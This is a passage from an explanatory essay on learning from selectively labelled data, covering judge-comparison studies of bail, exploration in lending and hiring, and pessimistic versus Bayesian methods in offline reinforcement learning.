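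The comparison can show what happens when an algorithm jails more people than the most lenient judge, but not when it jails fewer. It also keeps that judge's own 100 jailings in place, so it tests only the algorithm's additions to that judge's choices. It needs random assignment and enough cases from the lenient judge to make the count reliable.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used similar comparisons in a much larger study of bail, covering several hundred thousand New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Judges there are supposed to base bail decisions on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released, which makes this a natural task for machine learning. In one simulation, releasing people by predicted risk cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase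 in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

Both headline figures are given as "up to", and the second relies more heavily on an untested assumption. An algorithm that jails about two fifths fewer people has to release many whom judges jailed, so the estimate depends on an assumption about how those people would have behaved. Comparing judges gives some reason to trust that assumption for defendants whom lenient judges release and strict ones jail, but no such comparison is possible for defendants whom every judge jails.

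The recorded outcome is also narrower than what a judge cares about. Kleinberg and colleagues checked some alternatives, such as violent crime and racial inequity, but a judge may have aims that the data don't record. And a simulation in which the algorithm decides every case doesn't show what would happen if judges received its predictions and could overrule them.

The NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* summarizes a study that compared an algorithm alone with judges who could override its recommendations, holding each judge's release rate fixed. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 10% did better. The judges who did worse were more likely to have a background in law enforcement, and information irrelevant to the case swayed them more. Information the algorithm lacks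 probably helps some judges, but most judges would apparently have done better to follow the algorithm.

### From comparisons to estimates

Contraction evaluates a model that already exists. Chen and colleagues go further and use differences among decision makers to train a new one. They treat the assignment of a judge as an instrumental variable, which is something that influences the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Write Z for the judge. When the true outcome is simply whether a defendant would commit misconduct (Y* = 1 if so), their formula for a given kind of file is

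P(Y* = 1 | X) = Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X)

where DY counts as zero for anyone in jail. With two judges, this is the difference in misconduct divided by the difference in releases. If all the defendants in the example above had the same kind of file, it would give (140 − 100) / (900 − 700), or 20%.

The lenient judge released 200 more people and got 40 more cases of misconduct, so 20% is a reasonable estimate of the misconduct rate among defendants on whom the two judges differ. The formula applies this estimate to everyone with the same file, including the 100 whom even the lenient judge jailed. This is correct only if, among people with the same file, the choice of judge affects risky defendants' chances of release no more than safe defendants' chances. That seems unlikely if the judges are competent, since both would release the obviously safe. Chen and colleagues prove that their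 formula holds if and only if this condition is met, and they call such conditions overly strong.

A judge who finds more people liable may be better informed rather than harsher. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) illustrates this with three imaginary judges who decide whether people are liable for negligence. Each hears 1,000 cases, in which 600 people were negligent and 400 were careful. The first judge finds the most people liable, 59%, but is also the most accurate, and holds only 20 of the careful people liable. The third finds 51% liable, including 180 of the careful people.

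Suppose a wrong finding of liability raises a careful person's chance of being negligent in future from 10% to 20%. Then 42 of the first judge's 400 careful people will later be negligent, and 58 of the third judge's. Even with random assignment, a researcher who compared the two judges by their overall rates could conclude that findings of liability make careful people more careful, which is the opposite of the truth.

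### Ranges in place of single numbers

Without assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, the data support only a range. The lenient judge's records show 140 cases of misconduct among 1,000 defendants. If none of the 100 jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, the true rate is 14%, and if all of them would have, it is 24%. The strict judge's records alone would give a range from 10% to 40%. Since defendants were randomly assigned to judges, both ranges describe the same population, so the narrower one can be used for both judges' defendants. The estimate of 20% falls within that range, but the records are equally consistent with any other figure in it.

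Because ranges reflect the uncertainty from missing outcomes, they are least useful for the people who have been refused most often. If every judge had jailed 70% of some group, the range for that group would be 70 points wide no matter how many cases there were.

Sometimes a range is enough to make a decision. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask whether an existing algorithm could be replaced by one that is more accurate for two groups and no less fair. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong classifications, and fairness by how similar the two groups' acceptance rates are. The answer can decide a case in US employment law, because a selection procedure with a disparate impact is unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well.

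They assume nothing about how the outcomes went missing. Their criterion checks whether any values for the missing outcomes would make the existing algorithm one of the best available. If none would, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

A change can be certain to improve an algorithm's predictions even when some outcomes are unknown. Suppose an algorithm releases everyone in some category, in effect predicting no misconduct. Judges had released 90 of 100 such people in the past, and 60 of the 90 committed misconduct. Even if the other ten would all have behaved, predicting misconduct for the whole category would be right 60 times and wrong 40 times. If judges had released only 30 of the 100, and 20 of those had committed misconduct, the number who would commit misconduct if all were released could be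 anything from 20 to 90, and the records would not be enough to tell which prediction was better.

The guarantee covers only those measures of accuracy and fairness. For other measures, Liu and colleagues get exact answers by assuming that outcomes are missing at random and that every kind of person had some chance of a yes. A judge with private information would violate the first assumption, and a bank with a fixed cutoff would violate the second. Liu and colleagues are still preparing applications to real data, so we don't yet know how often the criterion finds an improvement in practice.

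### Borrowing the judgment of experts

If every expert refuses a certain kind of case, statistical corrections have no outcome data for such cases. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) proposes treating the experts' agreement as information. For example, physicians may never order a test for patients with certain symptoms because the answer is obvious, and a model could learn that answer from the physicians' decisions.

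De-Arteaga and colleagues' main data come from a child-abuse hotline, where call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate. The outcome is known only for the calls they send on, and usually only one worker has assessed each call. So the researchers train a model to predict the workers' decisions, then estimate how much each worker's past decisions influenced each prediction. If the model is confident, and its confidence does not depend on just one or two workers, they infer that the workers would agree. They use the workers' decision as the training label for those cases and the recorded outcome for the rest.

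De-Arteaga and colleagues also tested their method on a model trained to predict a proxy for risk. Models in use at child welfare hotlines predict whether a child will be placed in foster care, but the right response to a child at serious risk can be to support the family at home. They found that a model trained on foster placements missed cases that workers consistently treated as high risk. Their method significantly improved precision on those cases.

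The method assumes that experts who agree are right. If every loan officer refuses a group out of the same prejudice, the method will turn that prejudice into training labels, replacing the missing outcomes that had at least shown what the lender didn't know. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may share mistaken beliefs and that the data alone cannot rule this out. They suggest checking whether the inferred decisions differ between demographic groups, though they don't regard that check as conclusive. The experts' agreement is therefore more credible where they have had feedback from another source, as physicians often have, than where their own refusals have kept them from learning whether they were right.

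### Saying yes in order to learn

The remaining remedy is to create the missing data by accepting some people whom the current model would refuse. This is called exploration, and its theory comes from bandit problems, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. The lender in the table behaved like a greedy gambler, who always plays the machine with the best average so far. If a good machine pays badly in its first few rounds, a greedy gambler may never play it again and so never correct the low average.

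Selective labels are a particularly bare kind of bandit problem, because a refusal gives no information at all. Wei works out the best policy for the simplest version, in which all applicants look alike and each repays with the same unknown probability p. A repaid loan earns 1 − c and a default loses c, so lending is profitable if p is greater than c. In the example above, c is 0.85. After n outcomes, of which a share p̂ were repayments, the value of having this group as potential customers is

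V(n, p̂) = max{ p̂ − c + γ [ p̂ V(n+1, (np̂+1)/(n+1)) + (1 − p̂) V(n+1, np̂/(n+1)) ], 0 }

Here n and p̂ include some imaginary outcomes that represent the lender's prior. The first term, p̂ − c, is the expected profit on the next loan. The square brackets hold the value of the lender's position after seeing whether that loan was repaid. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes profits from later applicants count for less. The zero is the value of refusing, because a lender that refuses learns nothing and so will refuse the next applicant too.

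The best policy is to lend while p̂ is above a threshold that depends on n, starting below c and rising towards it as outcomes accumulate. The lender should therefore make some early loans that it expects to lose money on, because they may reveal a good group. Once p̂ falls below the threshold, the lender stops lending to that group for ever. Even the best policy will permanently refuse some groups that deserved loans, because finding them would cost the lender more than it would earn from them.

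The answer changes if the lender maximizes its average profit over an endless series of applicants, with no discounting. Wei proves that it should then accept applicants with some positive probability, whatever the record so far. Wrongly refusing a good group for ever lowers that average, while a finite number of bad loans doesn't affect it. No real lender has infinitely many applicants, so the theorem is better read as showing how much the case for refusing a group permanently depends on discounting future profit.

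### When a trial pays for itself

Suppose a repaid loan earns $150, a default costs $850, and a lender initially thinks a group's true default rate is equally likely to be 10% or 20%. After 4 defaults in 20 loans, Bayes' rule puts the probability of the 10% rate at 29%. The lender would earn an average of $50 per loan at the 10% rate and lose $50 at the 20% rate, so another loan has an expected loss of about $21. A greedy lender would therefore stop lending to the group.

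Suppose that the lender instead makes 20 more loans and continues only if the combined record then favours the good rate, which requires at most one new default. The trial costs about $417 on average. A good group passes it 39% of the time and a bad group 7% of the time. After the trial, the expected gain is about

$50 × (0.29 × 0.39 − 0.71 × 0.07) ≈ $3.26

for each later applicant. The trial pays for itself if at least 128 more people from the group will apply.

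With discounting, the trial is worthwhile only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.993 per applicant. That means an annual interest rate below about 9% if one person from the group applies each month, or below about 1.5% if only two apply each year. Being able to end a trial early would make it somewhat cheaper. But a lender that explores exactly as much as its own profit justifies would still give up on small groups sooner than on large ones, because what it learns about a small group applies to fewer later loans.

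### Two ways to explore

One common rule, the upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's estimate, whereas pessimism subtracts a penalty. Suppose the lender applies UCB by subtracting one standard error from each group's observed default rate. A group with 4 defaults in 20 loans has an observed rate of 20% and a standard error of 8.9 points, so its optimistic rate is 11.1% and it gets more loans. A group with 40 defaults in 200 loans has the same observed rate but a standard error of 2.8 points, so its optimistic rate is 17.2% and the lender refuses it. In the first round, this rule would reduce wrongful refusals from 13% to 4%. It would also raise the share of bad groups accepted from 41% to 63%, but lending to those groups produces the data that correct the mistakes.

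The other way is to accept a few refused applicants by lottery. Wei cites a result by Kilbertus and colleagues that data from a policy with a fixed cutoff may never be enough to find the best policy, but if the policy gives everyone some chance of acceptance, later analysts can learn the best policy from its records. They know each person's chance of acceptance, so they can use inverse probability weighting without guessing what the decision maker saw. However, a lottery is wasteful because it spends as much on applicants the lender already understands as on those it does not.

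### An algorithm that values uncertainty in hiring

The best evidence from real records comes from hiring. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) studied a Fortune 500 company's applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They built two algorithms to choose whom to interview. Both estimated the chance that an applicant would receive and accept an offer if interviewed, and updated as new outcomes came in. The first, a supervised model, picked the applicants with the highest estimates. The second used an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, so if two applicants had equal estimates, it ranked the one with the more uncertain estimate higher.

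| Who selects | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Estimated share hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 32% |
| UCB model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms found far more applicants whom the company would want to hire, but the supervised model cut the share of Black and Hispanic applicants by more than half, while the UCB model more than doubled it. The UCB model did this without being told to seek diversity, because it favoured combinations of features that were rare in its data, and those were more common among applicants from underrepresented groups. Even when Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the algorithms, the share of Black, Hispanic and female applicants rose relative to the recruiters' choices. This matters because explicit quotas often face legal challenges. The UCB model also chose better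 applicants than a supervised model with quotas for each group.

The company never used either algorithm, so Li and colleagues had to solve a selective-labels problem too, because they knew hiring outcomes only for the people whom recruiters had interviewed. They estimated the 27% and 32% by inverse probability weighting, which assumes here that the recruiters did not act on useful information missing from the data. That is plausible, because recruiters saw little beyond the résumé and did not meet applicants before choosing whom to interview. The assumption can also be checked directly, because the company assigned résumés to screeners at random. If screeners had been spotting talent that the data did not show, applicants who got past strict screeners should have done better than those who got past lenient ones, but they did no better.

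The weighting is least reliable for applicants who resemble hardly anyone the company had interviewed, and a UCB model favors those applicants. The algorithms could also learn only from applicants whom recruiters had interviewed, so the study could not test what the UCB model would discover if it explored freely. And "hired" means that the company's own interviewers approved, so any bias in their decisions would appear in the data as a fact about the applicant. Job ratings and promotions for a small number of hires were consistent with the main result. The study gives strong evidence that the recruiters were leaving good applicants out, but weaker evidence for the exact size of the gains.

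### Who bears the cost

The five-point gap between 32% and 27% is a reasonable first estimate of the loss from exploring, though it is too uncertain to take literally. The company would bear most of that loss, because some interviews would lead nowhere and some good applicants would miss out on interviews to people the company was less sure about. Some of those good applicants would be worse off too. In return, the company would judge later applicants better, and people from unfamiliar backgrounds would get more interviews immediately.

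Hiring is a favourable case for exploration because an interview lets an employer learn about a candidate without hiring them. An extra diagnostic test can also reveal a missing outcome at little risk to the patient. A loan is riskier because the borrower may default and end up worse off than if the bank had refused, while later applicants from the same group benefit from what the bank learned. Smaller first loans would limit the harm to both sides. With bail, most of the risk falls on people who never agreed to an experiment, since a defendant released so that the court can learn might hurt somebody. But refusing to explore keeps harmless defendants in jail, also without their consent, because of an untested prediction.

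Private lenders may also explore too little because they can't keep what they learn to themselves. If a bank lends to a neglected group and reports the repayments to a credit bureau, its competitors can see which borrowers repaid and offer them better terms. The first bank bears all the losses from defaults but keeps only some of the good customers. A government that wanted more exploration could share the losses, for instance by guaranteeing part of each loan, on condition that the bank records the outcomes.

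## Pessimism when learning from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy for a sequence of actions from a fixed dataset, with no new trials. A lender can make a few more loans to find out whether a group repays, but a hospital that wants a better way to dose a drug in intensive care can't let a half-trained program try out doses on patients. It has to learn from years of records of what doctors gave and what happened next. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) gives precision medicine and self-driving cars as examples of fields where new trials can be costly or risky but old records are abundant.

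The records contain outcomes only for the doses that doctors chose, so selective labels are a problem here too. Each dose also changes the patient's condition, which affects the next decision. After several doses, a new policy can lead to conditions that rarely appear in the records, and training provides no new outcomes to correct its mistakes there.

### How a planner exploits its model

Many offline methods train a world model on the dataset and then search it for the plan or policy with the highest predicted reward. If the model is too optimistic about some states, plans that pass through them score well, so the search tends to pick them. Researchers call this model exploitation. It is the optimizer's curse applied to plans, which far outnumber single actions. Choosing among ten actions at each of ten steps gives ten billion possible plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* dates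 the term to about 2018, but engineers have known since at least the 1990s that controllers tuned in simulation exploit flaws in the simulated physics.

*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) gives an example from a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. The planner sampled action sequences, kept those with the lowest predicted cost, and sampled more like them. It found actions with a predicted cost of 4.40, lower than the 4.75 predicted for an expert's actions. But its largest action was 2.32 times the expert's largest, well away from the demonstrated behaviour.

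This is a single run, chosen as an illustration. Pham and Bera also built a planner that starts from actions like those in the data, stays within the permitted range and must satisfy a second measure of success. This planner raised average success on four tasks from 77.5% to 94.8%. But the second measure is computed from the same predicted state as the first, so it can't detect an error in that prediction.

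Errors also compound over a long plan. Each prediction is the starting point for the next, so after a small mistake the model predicts from a slightly wrong state, and its next prediction may be worse. Suppose that at every step a model of a robot increases the existing error by 5% and adds 1 millimetre. The total error is about 13 millimetres after 10 steps and 2.6 metres after 100.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) compared two versions of a rebuilt model of a four-legged robot. Over 368 steps of new data, about seven seconds, the version trained to predict only the next step had four times the error of a forecast that always gave the average state. The version trained on its own longer forecasts had little more than half the error of that constant forecast. Better training therefore reduces error a great deal, but a planner still exploits whatever errors remain.

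### A choice among 100 actions

The case for pessimism is easiest to see in a one-step problem. Suppose an agent must choose among 100 actions, each of which either succeeds (1) or fails (0). The first succeeds 60% of the time, and the dataset contains 1,000 trials of it. The other 99 each succeed 40% of the time, and the dataset contains one trial of each.

The first action's average will be very close to 0.6. About 40 of the other 99 will have succeeded in their only trial, so they have an average of 1. An agent that picks the action with the highest average will choose one of these unless all 99 failed, which has a probability of 0.6⁹⁹, or about 10⁻²². It therefore almost surely picks an action worth 0.4, and a million more trials of the first action wouldn't change that.

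A pessimistic agent ranks the actions by a lower confidence bound, a value that the truth is unlikely to fall below. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n trials misses the true value by more than t with a probability of at most 2 exp(−2nt²). To keep the chance of any miss among the 100 actions below 5%, the agent sets

200 exp(−2nt²) = 0.05, so t = √(ln 4000 / 2n) ≈ 2.04/√n

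The first action's lower bound is 0.6 − 0.064 = 0.536. An action tried once with a lucky result has a lower bound of 1 − 2.04 = −1.04, so the agent takes the first action.

Now suppose that one of the 99 actions actually succeeds 90% of the time. Its lower bound is below zero even if its only trial succeeded, so the pessimistic agent never picks it and loses 0.3 on every choice. An agent that picks the highest average does worse. About 40 others also succeeded, so it picks the good action only about 2% of the time and otherwise loses 0.5.

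For a single choice, the pessimistic agent does about as well as the data allow. If it faces the same choice many times and can learn as it goes, missing the best action is a much bigger loss. Trying each of the 99 actions 20 more times would yield about 386 fewer successes than always taking the first action. But it would very probably identify the best action, and taking that action from then on would make up the difference within about 1,300 further choices.

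### Where the loss comes from

Jin and colleagues split the loss of any offline method into three parts. Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the learned one, and let Q̂(s, a) be the learned estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Define the error

ι(s, a) = [true expected reward + true average of the estimated value of the next state] − Q̂(s, a)

so that ι is negative where the estimate is too high. Over a plan of H steps, the loss is then

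loss = − Σₕ E_π̂[ιₕ] + Σₕ E_π*[ιₕ] + Σₕ E_π*[ Q̂ₕ(s, a*) − Q̂ₕ(s, â) ]

where a* and â are the actions that the best and the learned policy take in state s, and the subscript on E shows whose path the average follows.

Jin and colleagues call the first sum spurious correlation. It arises because the same data determine both the estimates and the policy, and it is large when the learned policy leads to places where the estimates are too high. In a one-step problem, it is exactly the disappointment that Smith and Winkler studied. The second sum, intrinsic uncertainty, is the error along the best policy's path. The third, optimization error, is zero or negative if the agent always takes the action it scores highest. The table gives the three sums for the 100 actions, assuming that the best action's single trial succeeded and counting any bound below zero as zero.

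| Best action | Rule | Spurious correlation | Intrinsic uncertainty | Optimization error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 0.6, tried 1,000 times | Highest average | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Worth 0.6, tried 1,000 times | Lower bound | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Worth 0.9, tried once | Highest average (usual result) | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Worth 0.9, tried once | Lower bound | −0.06 | 0.90 | −0.54 | 0.30 |

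Pessimism removes the loss from spurious correlation in both cases. When the data barely cover the best action, the remaining loss comes from intrinsic uncertainty.

### A pessimistic algorithm and its guarantee

Jin and colleagues extend the lower bound to plans of many steps with an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration, which works backwards from the end:

1. Start at the last step and set the value of everything after it to zero.
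2. For each state and action, use the data to estimate the immediate reward plus the value of the state that follows.
3. Subtract a penalty Γ(s, a). The penalties must be large enough that, with high probability, no estimate anywhere is wrong by more than its penalty.
4. Raise any negative result to zero, and cap the rest at the most reward that could still be earned.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest result and record that result as the state's value.
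6. Move one step earlier and repeat with these values.

Penalized values pass back to earlier steps, so an early action that leads towards poorly recorded states gets a low score even if the action itself is common in the data.

If the penalties are valid, the algorithm guarantees that

loss ≤ 2 Σₕ E_π*[ Γₕ(s, a) ]

Subtracting Γ ensures that no estimate is too high, so ι is never negative and the first sum can't add to the loss. The third sum can't add to it either, so the loss is at most the second sum. Each ι is at most 2Γ, because the estimation error and the penalty each contribute at most Γ. The loss is therefore at most twice the total penalty along the best policy's path.

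The guarantee requires the data to cover only the best policy, so a thousand terrible actions that nobody recorded do no harm. In the simplest version, with a fixed set of states and predictable moves, the penalty for each step is proportional to 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the data contain that state and action. If the best plan has ten steps, nine with 10,000 records each and one with a single record, the step with a single record accounts for almost 90% of the bound.

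With good coverage, a plan twice as long also needs about 16 times as many recorded runs for the same guarantee, because the bound grows with the square of the plan's length and shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

No algorithm can eliminate the loss caused by poor coverage of the best policy. Suppose a hospital's usual drug works for 60% of patients, and a drug it has never tried could work for either 90% or 10%. The hospital's records are the same in both cases, so any method that learns only from them makes the same choice. Avoiding the new drug loses 30 percentage points if it works for 90% of patients, and prescribing it loses 50 if it works for 10%. Jin and colleagues prove more generally that for any algorithm, there is some environment and dataset where the expected loss is at least a constant multiple of the uncertainty along the best policy's path. This lower bound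 matches their algorithm's guarantee, apart from factors that depend on the length of the plan and the complexity of the model.

The algorithm is therefore close to the best possible in the worst case. The theorem assumes that the penalties cover the errors, and it doesn't imply that the algorithm is best on average over the environments an agent is likely to meet.

### Three practical forms of pessimism

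Neural networks don't come with valid penalties, so engineers use substitutes. Three methods from 2020 set the pattern.

MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several world models, and the agent plans with a penalized reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u is the measure of uncertainty and λ is the weight of the penalty. Some versions use the spread of the models' average predictions as u, while *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the largest standard deviation that any one model predicts.

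Suppose a warehouse robot can take a corridor that appears often in its records or a ramp that never does. Five models all predict a reward of about 6 for the corridor. For the ramp they predict 12, 3, 10, 2 and 8, which average 7 with a standard deviation of 3.9. A robot that compared only the averages would take the ramp. A pessimistic robot subtracts λ times the standard deviation from each average. With λ = 1, the ramp scores 3.1 and the robot takes the corridor. With λ below about 0.26, it takes the ramp.

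MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, instead ends the imagined run in a bad state with a large penalty when the models disagree by more than a set amount. Below that threshold, the agent treats the model as reliable. MOPO would let the robot use the ramp if the predicted reward were high enough, but MOReL would rule it out regardless of the predicted reward. *UNIQ* (2026) describes the penalty in the limit as minus infinity.

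Conservative Q-learning (CQL), by Aviral Kumar and colleagues, needs no world model. It learns Q-values, the estimated future reward of each action in each state, directly from the records. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes CQL as adding a training term that penalizes the values of actions the data don't support. No robot has used the ramp, so CQL lowers the value of using it.

Jin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that these methods had succeeded in experiments while theory lagged behind. The methods' scores now look modest. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) lists average scores across 12 datasets of simulated running and hopping from the D4RL benchmark, where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. CQL scores 61.6 and MOPO 70.3. The best method in the table, a more recent one that also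 uses pessimism, scores 83.6.

### Whether the penalties are the right size

A penalty has to rank states by how wrong the model is likely to be and be large enough. Singh tested both on RWM-U, a descendant of MOPO that uses five predictors of a four-legged robot's motion. The ranking was good, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect) between the predictors' disagreement and the model's error at 100 steps, the length the method uses for planning.

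The predicted spread was much too small. If it were calibrated and errors were normal, 68% of errors would be smaller than one predicted standard deviation, but only 4.6% were. If the errors were normal, the spread was about 17 times too small.

Singh found several causes. The five predictors share most of their network, so their predictions can differ only in how they use the shared part's output. The released program also feeds all five the average of their predictions at each step, which stops their differences from building up as the errors do. Letting each predictor continue from its own forecasts raised the 4.6% to 33%. Even at a single step, the errors were larger than the spread of the predictions implied.

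A penalty must be the right size as well as rank the actions' uncertainty correctly. In the example with 100 actions, the optimizer chooses correctly with a penalty of 2.04/√n. A penalty one fifth as large ranks their uncertainty in the same order but fails, because an action with a single lucky trial scores 0.593 and the well-tested action scores 0.587. If the uncertainty estimate is too small by a constant factor, an engineer can compensate by raising λ. For RWM-U, however, the shortfall changes with the length of the forecast, so no single λ fits all lengths. Singh could restore the 68% figure by rescaling the spread separately for each length, but large errors were still too frequent.

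This is strong evidence that the penalty doesn't meet the condition in Jin and colleagues' theorem, at least for this robot. Singh used only one robot, one gait and 200 seconds of data, and trained no policy, so we don't know whether this failure leads to worse behaviour. *UNIQ* draws a similar distinction between ranking and size, and uses held-out data to adjust the size, but held-out data can't set the right size for places with no records.

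### Averaging over plausible models

Other critics think the penalties are too timid. A conservative method looks for the policy that does best in the worst environment consistent with the data, or something close to it. A Bayesian method looks for the policy that does best on average over all plausible environments m:

conservative: max_π min_m J(π, m)

Bayesian: max_π E_m[ J(π, m) ]

J(π, m) is the total reward that policy π would earn in environment m. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that a Bayesian agent differs from a pessimistic one by treating unseen actions as uncertain rather than bad. The Bayesian agent can also adapt once it is in use, because it keeps a record of what has happened so far and gives more weight to the models that predicted it.

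Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and the data cover only that machine. With a large enough penalty, an agent plays it forever. Their Bayesian agent briefly tries the second machine and keeps whichever seems better. As a rough illustration of the difference, suppose an agent with 100 plays tries the unknown machine ten times, stays with it after at least six wins, and otherwise returns to the first. On average, it wins about 3 fewer times than the cautious agent if the unknown machine pays out 30% of the time, and about 29 more times if it pays out 80% of the time.

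The average depends on a prior, as shrinkage did. The models have no data on the second machine, so their guesses about it come from how the engineers built and initialized the models. In this experiment the guesses happened to fall on both sides of 50%. If they had all been low, the Bayesian agent would have had no reason to try the second machine.

To use the idea on harder tasks, Ni and colleagues built an algorithm called NEUBAY. It trains 100 world models and uses one, picked at random, for the whole of each imagined run, so that the agent learns to work out which kind of world it is in. It has no penalty for uncertainty. When the models disagree more than they ever do on the recorded data, the run stops and the agent fills in the rest with its own estimate of future reward, whereas MOReL would end the run in a bad state.

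That estimate tends to be too high, so NEUBAY uses long runs to reduce its weight in the total. If rewards lose 1% of their weight at each step, an estimate made after 5 steps has a weight of 0.95, while one made after 500 steps has a weight of 0.007. NEUBAY's runs often last 64 to 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues used a stricter stopping rule, which ended runs once disagreement was higher than on 90% of the data, the average D4RL score fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

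Ni and colleagues present this approach as avoiding explicit conservatism, and it indeed has no pessimistic term. But the stopping rule still keeps the agent from planning through regions unlike its data, which is part of what the penalty used to do.

Two 2026 papers led by Hongqiang Lin fall at different points between the extremes. In *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) sample a set of models, keep the k that predict the lowest value, and average those with more weight on the lowest. For the warehouse ramp, k = 1 would give the worst case, 2. With equal weights, k = 3 would give 4.3 and k = 5 would give the full average, 7. An engineer can thus set the pessimism anywhere between the worst case and the average.

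*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method it calls pessimism-free. The method samples models instead of penalizing disagreement among them, and the paper reports better results than the leading methods. But to keep the policy near the data, the method also penalizes departures from a reference policy. It gives more weight to models that agree with the agent's current value estimates, so it could favour models that share those estimates' mistakes.

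### What the benchmarks show

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. It set a new best average score on 7 of them, though only 3 of those gains were statistically significant. In every group of tasks, it scored lower on average than the best conservative methods. The gap was small for D4RL running and hopping tasks (80.1 against 83.6), larger for a similar benchmark with narrower data (64.7 against 73.3), and very large for mazes that a simulated ant has to cross (28.8 against 64.9).

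NEUBAY's results depended on the type of data more than the overall average suggests. Ni and colleagues count it among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies, 5 of 7 with medium-quality behaviour and moderate coverage, and only 3 of 15 with medium-quality behaviour and narrow coverage. This fits the theory reasonably well, because staying close to the data loses little when they come from a fairly good policy but means behaving poorly when they come from a poor one.

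They also added penalties of increasing weight to NEUBAY itself. The table gives average scores, excluding a few tasks where the scores were zero.

| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running and hopping (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL running and hopping (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
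| Ant mazes (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Heavy penalties clearly hurt on average, but a penalty helped a lot on some datasets. On one dataset of a hopping robot with medium-quality behaviour, it raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The comparison also favours having no penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for the version without one. This tuning could matter a lot. In the ant mazes, adding a penalty to NEUBAY ruined its performance, yet a method designed around conservatism scored far higher than NEUBAY on the same benchmark.

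To get these scores, Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by checking how well the finished policy did in the real simulator. They note that this is common practice, including for the methods they compare against, but a hospital couldn't do it without running the trials it wanted to avoid. Adapting during use is also riskier in a hospital, where an unfamiliar dose may kill a patient, than in a simulator, where a robot that tries an unfamiliar movement may lose a few points. Averaging over plausible models is more attractive when mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, and a benchmark that scores only average reward will tend to make it look better than it would be in an intensive care unit.

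### Planners that hardly exploit their models

Some planners do little harm even without a penalty. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) trained a model from fixed data for a simulated robot that has to reach goals without touching hazards. The planner improves a sampled plan by solving a series of simpler optimization problems. Younger found no evidence that this more precise search exploited the model more than sampling alone did. The system already had caution built in, because its long-term value estimate was trained using only actions found in the data.

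Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, studied agents that gather new data as they learn. They added an uncertainty penalty to two existing planners. The penalty slightly helped the first on two of three groups of tasks and lowered the second's scores on all three. They attribute the small benefit for the first planner to its smaller errors in estimating value. Removing the penalty from their own planner lowered the score for a running humanoid only from 531 to 524 and raised the success rate at pressing a button from 67% to 100%, but each figure comes from only three training runs.

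These agents could correct their models with new experience, which offline agents can't do. A penalty makes more sense for an agent that can't check its predictions. The penalty's weight should depend on how wrong the model is in the states the planner reaches, which is hard to know from a fixed dataset.

### What the data missed stays unvisited

Pessimism stops an agent from exploiting errors by keeping it near its data. If the agent's own experience is later added to the dataset, it adds records where there were already many. In the example with 100 actions, suppose the pessimistic agent chooses the first action 10,000 more times. That action's lower bound rises from 0.536 to about 0.581, while the bound of the action worth 0.9 stays the same. The agent now has a more accurate estimate for the first action but is further from trying the better one.

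A Bayesian agent that never visits an unfamiliar region can't learn which of its models of that region is right, because models that differ only there predict everything else equally well. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off* warns that penalties may restrict exploration even after an agent is allowed new trials. It proposes training several policies with different degrees of optimism and choosing among them in each state.

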